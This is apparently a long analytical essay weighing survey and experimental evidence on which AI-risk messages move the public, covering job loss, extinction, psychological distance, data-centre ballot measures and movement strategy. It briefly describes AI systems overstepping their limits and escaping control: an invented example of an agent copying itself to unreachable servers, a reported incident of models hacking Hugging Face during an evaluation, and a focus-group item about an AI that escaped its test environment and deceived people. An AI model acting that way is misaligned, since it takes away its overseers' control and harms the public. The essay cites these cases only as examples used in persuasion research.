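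The argument for avoiding thoughts of death comes from terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people defend their self-esteem and existing view of the world. Trippenbach and colleagues call the principle well established, but its experimental record is mixed. In a classic 1994 experiment, Americans who had thought about their own death showed a stronger preference for a writer who praised the United States over one who criticised it. Many Labs 4, in which more than a dozen laboratories repeated the experiment, failed to reproduce this effect. Defenders of the theory objected that the project had departed from its planned sample sizes. The failure doesn't refute the whole theory, but it makes the theory a shaky basis for choosing a campaign message.

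The explanation also fits the ranking poorly. Weapons of mass destruction, which kill people in large numbers, ranked above inequality and mental health. Trippenbach and colleagues' main evidence of public interest in harm to children is the response to teenagers' suicides, which are also reminders of death. People also don't generally refuse to consider extinction when a pollster raises it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a July 2023 poll in which 70% of American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Agreeing with a pollster takes no effort, but people who were defending themselves against the idea would presumably have agreed less often.

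Even if the theory is correct, its prediction for AI isn't obvious. Someone whose worldview includes a deep distrust of technology companies might defend that worldview by joining the campaign.

Experiments have repeatedly found that people underestimate exponential growth. For example, something that doubles every year is 1,024 times its original size after ten years, but someone who adds the first year's increase each time would expect it to be 11 times as large. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that the public therefore finds scenarios of rapid AI progress unrealistic and dismisses them.

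The public doesn't seem complacent about the speed of AI progress, though many people may misjudge it. In a Blue Rose Research survey from early 2026, 57% of Americans said AI was advancing too fast and 2% said too slowly. People can think this without understanding how doubling works. If they underestimate progress, they should also underestimate how many jobs AI will replace, yet the messages about jobs ranked first. Underestimating progress could explain why the extinction messages ranked lower only if those messages depended more on rapid growth.

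Lack of personal reference is the most plausible of the three explanations, because nobody has experienced an AI takeover but most people know someone who has lost a job. Trippenbach and colleagues start from the self-reference effect, which is the tendency to remember information better after relating it to oneself. They extend it to the broader claim that people respond to dangers they can connect with their own experience. However, the effect is about memory, whereas the MaxDiff test asked people to compare messages they could see.

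Still, people respond to "personal" harms for reasons beyond their own risk. People aged 65 and over with adult children responded especially strongly to the jobs messages, though many of them have presumably retired. People without children ranked the children theme second. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, the warning about jobs increased demand for government action without changing people's estimates of their own chance of losing work. Blue Rose Research found that 79% of Americans were concerned about young people finding fewer jobs because of AI, while 56% were concerned that they or a family member would lose a job to it within a year. The one-year limit in the second question may explain part of that gap, but Eom and colleagues' survey set no such limit and also found that people worried more about society than about themselves.

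A weaker version of the explanation is still consistent with these findings. People may need to recognise the victim, such as a grandchild or a neighbour, but may not need to expect harm to themselves. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they took their psychological theories from other fields and had no direct experimental evidence that those theories apply to messages about AI. Their survey shows which messages people preferred, but all three explanations for that preference remain guesses.

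### Which harm a message names, and how concretely

These invented examples show that a message can describe a catastrophe in concrete detail or an everyday harm in vague terms, although the title *From Catastrophic to Concrete* suggests that "catastrophic" and "concrete" are opposites.

| Harm | General wording | Concrete wording |
|---|---|---|
| Lost jobs | AI will disrupt the labour market | An insurer in Ohio replaces 200 claims clerks with software |
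| Extinction | AI threatens the future of humanity | An AI agent copies itself to servers its developers can't reach, then orders the materials for a new virus |

A message about clerks and a message about "the future of humanity" differ in both the harm they describe and their level of detail. If more people respond to the message about clerks, a campaigner can't tell whether to stop talking about extinction or to describe it more concretely. Trippenbach and colleagues matched their messages for length, but that doesn't make them equally concrete.

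The results for their six themes only partly fit a split between everyday harms that did well and catastrophes that did badly. Inequality, which they call abstract, did poorly even though people can see it around them. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well despite threatening a catastrophe, perhaps because people already know what a nuclear bomb does. The vivid sentence about the therapist did badly, so a personal story isn't enough. Familiarity may explain this pattern better than scale does, but that explanation was made after seeing the results and rests on 18 sentences.

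AI Impacts' polls roughly compare different ways of describing the same harm, since all ten real arguments concerned extinction or disempowerment. The arguments that raised estimates of the risk most described familiar human processes getting out of control, such as dangerous tools or change that comes too fast. Arguments about dangerous new agents, such as a second intelligent species, came next. More technical arguments, about the opacity of AI systems or the interactions of many agents, did worse. The argument from expert opinion did worst, and one reader suggested this was because it gave 5% as an example of the experts' estimate, well below the participants' own average. These results suggest that the way a message describes extinction matters, but only about 45 people read each argument, so the order could easily change in a second poll.

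Everyday harms have an advantage over extinction because they have already happened to somebody. Trippenbach and colleagues show that searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025, when the media covered the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California. Searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time, after staying near zero through years of warnings about extinction. But this compares a news event with a general warning, so it doesn't show that children are a better theme than extinction. A well-documented incident in which an AI system escaped human control might produce a similar jump.

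More detail can also backfire. *The As-If Machine* (2026), a study of personalised scenarios about policy risks, warns that "more specificity is not always more credible". It also cites earlier research in which stories that focused too narrowly on one case failed to change people's attitudes to the wider system. A reader may pity a clerk and blame the insurer that dismissed them, without concluding that AI needs new laws.

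To separate the two factors, researchers could randomly assign people to one of the four kinds of message in the table or to a control group, then count how many sign a petition. If 3% of the control group signed, roughly the rate among Battiston and colleagues' participants, the study would need about 5,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 4%. The total would be about 26,500 people, roughly 25 times as many as took part in the MaxDiff test.

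## Does it help to make the danger feel close?

Campaigners often try to make a danger feel closer by describing what it will do to the reader's own town, job or children within a few years. In tests, mostly about climate change, this sometimes raises concern but rarely changes what people do or plan to do. That gives little support to the idea that more people would act on AI risk if it seemed less remote. Yet Americans have acted in large numbers against the building of data centres, one consequence of AI that really is nearby.

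### Construal level theory

*Construal-level theory of psychological distance* (Trope and Liberman, 2010) defines psychological distance as how far something is from a person's own position, here and now. According to the theory, people think more abstractly about an event the further away it is in time, space, likelihood or relation to themselves. For example, someone invited to a wedding next year thinks about love and well-dressed guests, but the day before, she thinks about what to wear and how to get there.

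The theory doesn't imply that people are more likely to act on near events. Someone deciding whether to join a protest may think about their principles if it is a year away, and about who will look after the children if it is tomorrow. *“Proximising” climate change reconsidered*, which reports two experiments, likewise states in its abstract that reducing distance should change how people decide, but not in itself how willing they are to act. Participants who thought about climate change as distant relied more on their scepticism when deciding what to support, and those who thought about it as close relied more on fear.

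Campaigners have other reasons to prefer near dangers. *Framing and Communicating Climate Change* (Spence and Pidgeon, 2010) cites arguments from earlier research that local effects may seem more relevant, arouse more emotion and make the benefits of acting more tangible. People also tend to value a benefit next year much less than the same benefit today, which makes it hard to ask them for a sacrifice now to prevent harm decades away.

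The theory itself did badly in a large replication. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, collected data from 11,775 people in 78 laboratories. Participants considered actions that were close or distant in one of the four ways and chose between an abstract and a concrete description of each. For example, they could describe voting as influencing an election or as marking a ballot. In the table, a positive effect means that distance made people's choices more abstract, as the theory predicts. Effects are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers usually vary.

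| Kind of distance | How a message about AI might reduce it | Original experiment | Replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | "Within three years" instead of "this century" | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Space | A harm in the reader's own town | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Self | A victim who resembles the reader | No suitable study to repeat | −0.27 |
| Likelihood | A harm that has already happened once | No suitable study to repeat | 0.03 |

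The negative result for distance from oneself disappeared when the researchers controlled for the more positive tone of the abstract descriptions. Separate checks showed that people did feel the intended differences in distance, so weak experiments can't explain the other results. But the participants were mostly young, averaging 21.6 years old, and the experiments didn't measure fear or behaviour. The results cast doubt on the usual explanation of why distance should matter, but a danger that feels close might still move people for some other reason.

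### Climate surveys and experiments

The best-known evidence for making climate change feel close comes from *The Psychological Distance of Climate Change* (Spence, Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2012), which reports a survey of 1,822 people interviewed in Britain in early 2010. People were more concerned about climate change, and more prepared to cut their energy use, if they thought it was certain, would come soon, and would affect their own area and people like them. Beliefs about distance accounted for about 54% of the variation in concern, which is a strong relationship for a survey.

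Concern accounted for about three quarters of the link between how close climate change felt to people and how ready they were to save energy. This could be because a closer danger worries people and worry makes them act, as the campaigners argue. But people who already care about climate change may also be quicker to notice its effects nearby. The survey also measured only people's stated readiness to use less energy at home, which is quite different from joining a protest.

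However, people who thought climate change would mostly affect developing countries were more prepared to act, perhaps because they saw this as unjust. Spence and colleagues therefore recommended describing both local and distant effects. The University of Nottingham's press release about the survey, *Climate change message needs to be closer to home to hit home*, mentioned only local effects in its headline.

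Spence and Pidgeon found a possible drawback to making danger feel close in a 2010 experiment with 161 people. They presented the same information about climate change, with maps and images of flooding, as either local or distant. Participants judged the effects to be more severe when they were distant. The sample was small, but the result is plausible, since British readers may imagine floods at home as less destructive than floods abroad. A message about AI could lose force in the same way if it replaced a global catastrophe with a minor local inconvenience.

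Later evidence is mostly negative. Van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023), in *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated*, concluded from a systematic review that making climate change feel closer does not reliably increase climate action. The psychologist Ben Newell summarises their evidence in UNSW's *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'* (2023). In 27 international opinion polls, most people already saw climate change as happening now and nearby. In 30 studies that tried to change how distant it seemed, the reviewers found very little evidence of an effect on action. For example, people who watched videos about local effects had much the same intentions as people who watched videos about distant ones.

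Distance may still matter despite these results, since a message can't bring a danger much closer for people who already think it has arrived. Langlais, Mauduy and colleagues (2024), in *‘Going the distance’?*, add that the experiments often fail to make climate change feel substantially closer. But that failure also makes the method a poor use of a campaigner's time.

Making a danger feel close seems to affect beliefs and feelings more than behaviour. *When a bleak future comes closer* (2024) reports that when messages described the near future, frightening ones made people recognise a problem and feel involved more than hopeful ones did. In Vlasceanu and colleagues' study, making climate change feel closer raised belief in it but reduced tree planting.

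### When a personal threat makes people do less

A message can also discourage action by making a danger too personal. In *American Insecurity* (2015), the political scientist Adam Seth Levine asked why so few Americans campaign on the economic problems that worry them most, such as job loss, health costs and student debt. He argues that appeals on these issues discourage people from acting because they ask for money or time while reminding people that they have little of either to spare.

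Levine drew this conclusion from experiments. In a newspaper article that Maiello quotes in *Why Don't Overworked, Underpaid People Get Involved In Politics?*, he wrote that reminders of layoffs or of threats to Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, made people feel less able to afford a contribution. According to *Economic fears lead to political inaction*, he also said that this gap between caring and acting doesn't occur on issues unrelated to financial insecurity.

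In Riker and Ordeshook's formula, an appeal that makes the danger feel close, such as a warning about job loss, raises both the benefit of success (B) and the felt cost of acting (C). Which effect is larger should depend on what the appeal asks for. Asking a clerk who is worried about her job for $20 to fight automation reminds her that she may soon need the money, whereas signing a petition is free. A warning about extinction doesn't remind people of their bills, so it might raise more money than a warning about jobs even if fewer people find it compelling. No experiment has yet compared the two warnings.

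In *A new approach for evaluating climate change communication* (2017), Levine and Reuben Kline applied similar reasoning to climate appeals. They cite evidence that policy is more likely to change when both public opinion and collective action change, and argue that researchers should therefore judge every frame by its effect on both. An appeal that makes readers more worried about their own families but less willing to take part would fail that test.

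### Warnings about people's own jobs

Job loss seems nearer than extinction, but many people still expect it to happen to somebody else. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Why the AI job apocalypse (probably) won't happen* (2026) cites a March 2026 poll in which 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities and 30% worried about their own jobs. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues found in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (2026) that the average American worker put the chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20%. Campaigners can therefore do more to make this danger feel personal than they can with climate change.

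Studies that tried to make the danger feel close have had mixed results. Battiston and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Anelli and others, who showed workers videos of a language model doing the task they performed most often in their own occupation. The videos affected support for restrictive policies, such as an automation tax and AI regulation, but not support for redistribution. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) summarises older experiments, whose results also differ. One found that information about the risks of new technology increased support for slowing it down. In a series of others, information about the automation of jobs in general, or of the participant's own job, changed people's beliefs but not their policy preferences.

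Haslberger and colleagues tested direct experience of AI instead of a message. In July 2023 they gave 1,041 British adults with ChatGPT accounts three work tasks, such as improving an email about a dispute, and encouraged about half of them to use ChatGPT. Those who used it felt no more at risk of losing their jobs. They became more positive about AI, less likely to see it as a threat to humanity and less likely to support limits on its use. They also favoured more generous social policies, apparently out of concern for other workers. The same exercise might be more worrying now that chatbots are far more capable, but familiarity with AI can reassure people as well as alarm them.

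The experiment by Battiston and colleagues comes closest to testing whether warnings about jobs reduce political action. Its warning about lost jobs had no clear effect on willingness to sign a petition, which suggests that not every reminder of economic insecurity discourages people. Inattention probably doesn't explain the result, because participants had to answer questions about the statement correctly before they could continue.

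But this is only weak evidence against Levine. The petitions were free to sign, and the warning described AI's effect on the whole economy, not on the participant's own work. It didn't make people feel less secure in their own jobs, so it didn't produce the personal fear that Levine thinks discourages action. The experiment didn't test what happens when a message convinces a particular group of workers that their own jobs are next and then asks them for money.

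All three statements, even the optimistic one, slightly increased support for regulation, redistribution and education. Part of this change may have come from raising the subject of AI and asking people what governments should do about it, rather than from a sense of danger.

### Telling people that advanced AI will arrive soon

Many warnings about AI predict dramatic changes within a few years. Menon and Zhang (2025), in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, tested whether an early date makes people more concerned. In March 2024 they randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, by 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. The control group received no date.

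Warnings with earlier dates generally didn't increase concern about job loss, or support for retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation. Taken together, the three warnings did increase concern about unemployment, but they didn't change policy preferences. With about 610 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of less than about 8 percentage points on a yes-or-no question, so the date may still have a small effect.

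In UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the group that read about 2060 was significantly more worried about job loss than the control group. The researchers suggested that people may have found the later date more credible. Construal level theory treats unlikely events as more distant, so the 2026 date may have made the danger feel closer in time but also less likely, and therefore further away. An early date may help a campaign only when its audience already finds that date believable.

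That may have changed since March 2024, because AI has advanced so much that a warning about 2028 could now sound more plausible than a warning about 2026 did then. But many people already expected advanced AI soon. In a survey by the Sentience Institute (2023), Americans' median estimate was that AI would have general intelligence in two years. A campaign can't shock people who expect that by saying it is three years away.

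The experiment measured worry and policy support but not action, and it concerned jobs rather than extinction. An early date could discourage action. Spence and colleagues suggest that people who see climate change as distant may feel there is still time to prevent it, whereas someone who believes AI will escape human control next year may reasonably doubt that a letter to a legislator will help. In Witte's terms, the early date would then lead to fear control.

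### The votes on data centres

The clearest example of mass action on a nearby harm concerns data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states voted on 41 local measures about them and favoured new limits or requirements in 40, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Other counts are slightly higher. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand residents, where voters rejected extra reviews for certain industrial projects.

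Many of the measures capped a project's electricity demand, typically at 25 megawatts, and some applied only for a limited period, such as 180 days. One in Kansas imposed a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that 77% of voters across all the measures opposed data centre development. In Joliet, Illinois, where residents had long fought pollution from warehouses and lorries, the share was nearly 80%. Citizens had introduced more than half of the measures. A group opposed to data centres estimated that technology companies and their allies had outspent the local campaigns by about 100 to 1.

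The evidence about voters' reasons comes mainly from organisers and general polls. Jamil Davis, who canvassed in northern Florida for the group Black Voters Matter, told reporters that people raised utility bills and data centres almost every time he asked about their problems. Water use and air pollution were other common complaints. In an October poll by Ohio Northern University, 55% of Ohio adults opposed data centres in their communities and 57% supported legal restrictions and limits on power use. Keith Durkin, who directs the institute behind the poll, said in FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) that people in cities, suburbs and farming areas were equally worried about electricity bills and grid reliability. These reasons have little to do with AI escaping human control and would apply to any factory that used as much power and water.

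The votes are consistent with the climate experiments, because those experiments changed only how close a danger seemed. A data centre planned for the edge of town is physically close, so residents can see the site, compare electricity bills and attend the planning meeting. A campaign about extinction can describe the danger more vividly but can't give people that kind of experience.

Several things besides nearness made action easy. Answering one more question on the ballot took almost no extra effort. Voters knew exactly what to do, and the result could bind their local government. In a small town, each vote was more likely to matter than one person's email to Congress. Neighbours facing an outside developer already shared a group identity. Any of these advantages might have produced a large vote even if the harm had been less immediate.

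The 41 places were also not a random sample. Measures are most likely to reach the ballot where opponents are already numerous and organised, so 40 results out of 41 are weak evidence about towns where nobody collected signatures. The best evidence of action that takes effort is the work of the residents who got measures onto the ballot, but nobody has tested which messages persuaded them to do it. A useful experiment would send randomly chosen households leaflets about electricity bills, lost jobs or loss of control over AI, then compare how many people from each group came to a planning meeting.

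Successful local campaigns against data centers may also do little to reduce the risks of AI itself. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 local bans had delayed only three developments, with a combined capacity of 2.3 gigawatts, while developers expected to bring 38 gigawatts into operation by 2027. A company that one town turns away can build in another and still train the same AI models.

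## Can a campaign speak of present harms and catastrophe together?

Experiments with news headlines have found little evidence that warnings about extinction distract people from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography, at least for individual readers. Some critics argue that these warnings do distract people, in which case a campaign that talks about both would undermine half of its own message. Much less evidence exists on whether the two kinds of warning strengthen each other, and campaigners disagree about which should come first.

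### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this "distraction hypothesis" in three experiments between February and June 2024. All 10,800 participants came from Prolific. The first experiment had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. The researchers preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses before collecting any data.

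Participants read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that style would not vary between groups. In the first and third experiments, participants rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm. In the second and third, they rated how likely the harms were within ten years and how great their impact would be.

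The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses. Even if none of the effects were real, three or four would probably pass the usual test of statistical significance by chance, so the researchers adjusted their p-values. In the table, an adjusted p-value below 0.05 counts as significant.

| Rating after reading about existential risks | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
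| AI's capability of causing existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
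| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing existential harm, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. In the first experiment, they also made people think AI was more capable of causing immediate harm. Only one of the ten results points towards existential risk distracting people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk thought immediate harms would have less impact, but this result narrowly missed significance after the adjustment.

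The third, larger experiment didn't repeat that result. Its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies the true effect on perceived impact was probably between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4. A large distraction effect is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible.

Participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, but they rated the two about equally for impact, perhaps because a ten-point scale leaves little room to distinguish a biased decision from the end of humanity. Hoes and Gilardi also measured support for a petition on responsible AI development and whether people signed one, but they report results only for the ratings.

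Critics who say that warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms often mean that they distract legislators, regulators and funders, not individual readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, makes this distinction. It also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. A parliament has limited time for debate, even if its voters can worry about both. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023 after months of public warnings about extinction, also dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs, but one order is too little evidence to settle whether such warnings distract policymakers.

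Campaigners against everyday harms also face the accusation that they distract from other problems. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, worry that a focus on data centres obscures the growing power of AI companies. Concerns about AI probably don't all crowd each other out.

Naming several harms may have a different drawback. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* accepts the finding on distraction but points out that opponents can attack the weakest item on a list and ignore the rest. A campaign that mentions both jobs and extinction therefore has to be able to defend each claim separately.

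### A script that moves from jobs to catastrophe

Participants in the headline experiments read about only one kind of risk, so the results don't show how people respond to a message that combines them. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that heard combined messages. The research firm held two rounds, in late July and mid-August 2026, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. It recommends a script that presents the problems in this order.

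| Part of the script | Content |
|---|---|
| Current problems | Jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation, privacy |
| Emerging problems | An AI that escaped its test environment and deceived people |
| Future problems | People using AI to cause a catastrophe or control others, and AI itself threatening humans |
| Government action | Testing for risks, reporting of incidents, an emergency "kill switch", stricter export controls on chips, state safety laws, more local say over data centres |

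Engagious expected that discussing current problems first would earn enough credibility to introduce catastrophic ones, but this didn't work in the first round. Participants saw the future dangers as conjecture. As evidence of catastrophic risk, the script relied on warnings from the heads of AI companies, which conservatives in particular found unconvincing.

In the second round, the firm replaced those warnings with a real event. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI technology, during an evaluation (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Most participants hadn't heard about it, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, the story had a sizable persuasive effect, and the future dangers no longer seemed implausible.

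This suggests that starting with jobs isn't enough to make catastrophe believable, and that people also need an example of a similar event that has already happened. That would fit extinction's poor results in the Seismic Foundation's ranking, since none of the messages tested could draw on the Hugging Face incident. It also gives campaigners a reason to keep mentioning such incidents, because news that seems well known to people who follow AI may be new to everyone else.

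But the evidence is weak. Focus groups are small, and Engagious's summary gives neither their size nor their scores. No control group heard a different script. The firm also changed several things between rounds. It acknowledged in the new script that the dangers sounded like science fiction, which may have disarmed sceptics (participants brought up films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Terminator*). It also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which AI users didn't believe about themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanising. Any of these changes could have made the script more persuasive. Nobody heard the catastrophic risks first, so the tests can't show whether the order mattered.

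The first round also raises doubts about whether the campaign needed to mention catastrophe. Participants supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. A campaign that wants only those policies could perhaps leave catastrophe out. A campaign with a more drastic demand, such as a worldwide halt, would need to mention it, because few people would support a halt just to protect jobs or privacy.

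### Using everyday harms to win broader rules

Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigns to mobilise people around everyday harms and then use the pressure to win rules that also reduce catastrophic risks. For example, anger over suicides linked to chatbots could lead governments to require independent audits and safety tests before release, impose legal liability, and protect whistleblowers. An agency that already tests chatbots for harm to teenagers would have some of the staff and legal powers it would need to test for more dangerous abilities.

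They compare this to environmental policy, where separate concerns about air quality, biodiversity and energy security eventually merged into one agenda, but they don't treat the comparison as a prediction. A campaign might win only age limits or parental controls, which could calm the public without giving regulators wider powers. It might also provoke AI companies into organising against it and dismissing the subject as a moral panic. To avoid winning only narrow measures, they argue, campaigners have to present each harm as a sign that AI needs broader rules.

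*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 post by a technology entrepreneur, makes a similar case and describes a trial by the research group Social Change Lab. In March 2026, 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI and reported how willing they were to act. On an index of their answers, environmental harms scored 100, lost jobs 58 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. The index seems to be relative to the top-scoring harm, so a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of participants were willing to act. By the end of the study, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation, but that total doesn't show which harm persuaded them.

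The post's main precedent is Britain's Online Safety Act. After the death of Molly Russell, a teenager who had seen harmful material on Instagram, public attention moved from individual posts to how platforms chose what to show children. The law that followed covered far more than the original problem, and the government later extended it to AI chatbots after people used the chatbot Grok to make fake intimate images.

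This is good evidence that a law can expand. But this one expanded to cover other harms that online services do to their users, which is a smaller change than expanding to cover the control of an AI system that resists its developers. A rule on products sold to the public may not apply to a model that a company uses only internally. Spillover seems most likely when the original law creates general powers, such as a right to inspect any advanced model, and least likely when it bans one feature for one group of users.

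### Stating the danger plainly

Others think campaigners who believe AI could kill everyone should say so. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, has warned about advanced AI for many years. Its 2024 communications strategy stated that it wanted to convince major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and that nothing less would prevent AI from destroying humanity. MIRI contrasted this aim with the compromises that policymakers usually make. The spillover strategy has little appeal from that position, because a moderate law on chatbots would not prevent the catastrophe even if it passed.

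In *A case for courage when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares of MIRI argues that listeners notice whether a speaker is embarrassed. He says they are more likely to take the danger seriously if the speaker presents it as obvious and serious, and will treat the belief as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it. One reader agreed in part but thought this was mostly a special case of the benefits of confidence. If that reader is right, confidence would also help a speaker talking about lost jobs, so the argument gives no special reason to lead with extinction.

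ControlAI, a British nonprofit, also names the danger directly. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes videos ControlAI made with popular YouTube creators, including one titled "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, said there was a "massive awareness gap" among the public. One paid collaboration had 1.6 million views, while all the videos on ControlAI's own channel in 2025 and 2026 had just over 8,000 in total. The comparison shows how much a popular creator adds to a campaign's reach, but views don't measure whether people acted, and the creator's audience might have watched a video about jobs just as readily.

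*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that ControlAI's team of three persuaded more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures publicly. The post therefore recommends reserving warnings about extinction for politicians and talking to the public about everyday harms. That division is plausible, since a legislator in a private meeting has time to hear the argument and ask questions. For the same reason, success with legislators is weak evidence that the message would work on a leaflet.

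### Doubts about building a mass movement

Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025) that a popular movement would probably do more harm than good, whichever danger it named. He thinks that experts will have to keep changing what they ask for as the technology changes, and that mass movements can't easily follow. A movement that had united behind a pause at the level of GPT-4, a model from 2023, would now be demanding something unworkable. Road safety campaigners can count deaths and move on from seat belts to speed limits, but nobody can observe whether the risk of extinction has fallen.

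He also expects other causes to become the movement's main focus. To attract enough people, the movement would have to draw on fears about jobs, the environment and large technology companies, which are easier to campaign on than loss of control. Politicians could then satisfy the movement with rules that do little about catastrophic risk.

The movement might also damage existing public support. In 2025, 99 senators voted to strike down a proposed federal ban on state AI laws. Leicht thinks they did so partly because they believed the opposition to the ban was genuine. If wealthy donors had visibly organised that opposition, supporters of the ban could have dismissed it as fake. Extreme statements by protesters could also discredit experts working on the same subject. Leicht prefers narrow groups that speak for a real constituency, such as artists on copyright or the youth organisation Encode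 on sexual abuse material.

Leicht's case rests mostly on analogies and political judgement, and some of it fits later events poorly. The campaigns against data centres are hard to dismiss as the work of AI safety donors, because residents started many of them over their own electricity bills. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, from 2026, argues the opposite, that a broader base may be the only way for the field to get what it wants.

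Trippenbach and colleagues agree with Leicht that a movement focused narrowly on AI safety would be a mistake, and both would start with concerns people already have. They differ on whether to then connect those concerns to catastrophe. Leicht fears that doing so would make genuine support look manufactured, while Trippenbach and colleagues worry that without that connection the new rules will stay too narrow to help.

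### Whether it is honest to lead with another concern

Opening with lost jobs can look like a trick if a campaigner's main fear is extinction. A member of MIRI's communications staff wrote in *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)* that the organisation needs people to understand its words "to mean what they say". Leicht raised a practical concern in May 2025 on his blog *Threading the Needle*, arguing that obvious political opportunism can hurt AI policy. A worker who joined a campaign to protect her job might reasonably leave if she found that its leaders saw her job as a way to raise another subject.

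The reply is that a campaign can put one concern first without hiding or lying about the others. The script Engagious recommends starts with jobs but mentions the threat from AI itself before any request. Many people also sincerely worry about both.

This reply holds for campaigners who believe what they say about jobs and are open about their other worries. It fails if they exaggerate a harm they don't care about, or promote a law as child protection when they expect it to do nothing for children. A reasonable check is whether they would still defend the law if protecting children were its only benefit.

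### Cooperation between groups with different worries

Groups with different main worries about AI can work together if they agree on a demand. PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause in the development of advanced AI, welcomes people with any concern about AI as long as they support its proposed solutions. Its organising director, Felix De Simone, explained this policy in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, published in November 2025.

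Joint events in 2026 had mixed results. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* describes Stop the AI Race, a protest in San Francisco on 21 March. It drew about 200 people, compared with about 25 at earlier American protests on AI safety. Most of the protesters the reporter met feared an AI takeover, but several speakers talked about chatbots that encourage teenagers to kill themselves. The organisers asked each company to agree to pause if all the others did. They left the details open, which made it easier for people with different views to join.

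A march in London three weeks earlier, organised by PauseAI and the left-leaning group Pull the Plug, went less smoothly. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who fears extinction, thought most of the speeches were "frankly dumb". He had accepted that allies would disagree about a great deal, but felt he had lent his support to a general protest against large technology companies and got little in return. This is one person's account, and people from Pull the Plug may have had complaints of their own.

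Politicians have also crossed party lines. Common Dreams reported that in September 2026, the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, headlined a forum in Washington called the Pro-Human Assembly. But appearing together takes less commitment than backing the same candidate. In a Democratic primary in North Carolina that March, Sanders endorsed Nida Allam, while a political fund led by the AI safety advocate Brad Carson backed her opponent, Valerie Foushee, who narrowly won.

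Data centres cause more friction, because the groups disagree about facts as well as priorities. In September 2025, hundreds of people came to a planning meeting in Howell Township, Michigan, that normally attracted about three. Almost two thirds of those who spoke against the proposed data centre mentioned its water use. Understanding AI argues that data centres use little water compared with factories or farms, and many people in AI safety agree. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, told Transformer that passionate people who misunderstand the problem would overwhelm an alliance with broader anti-AI groups, citing water use as an example.

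Correcting such claims can also drive allies away. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* argues that corrections about data centres do AI safety more harm than good, because they make residents feel that experts think they are stupid. It suggests correcting mistakes while acknowledging the wider complaint that companies care little about the places where they build. Leaving mistakes uncorrected would be risky for a campaign that asks the public to trust its claims about extinction. A campaigner could honestly talk about electricity instead, since data centres use a lot of it and other customers sometimes pay for the upgrades. Water use may also be a real problem in a dry town, even if the national total is small.

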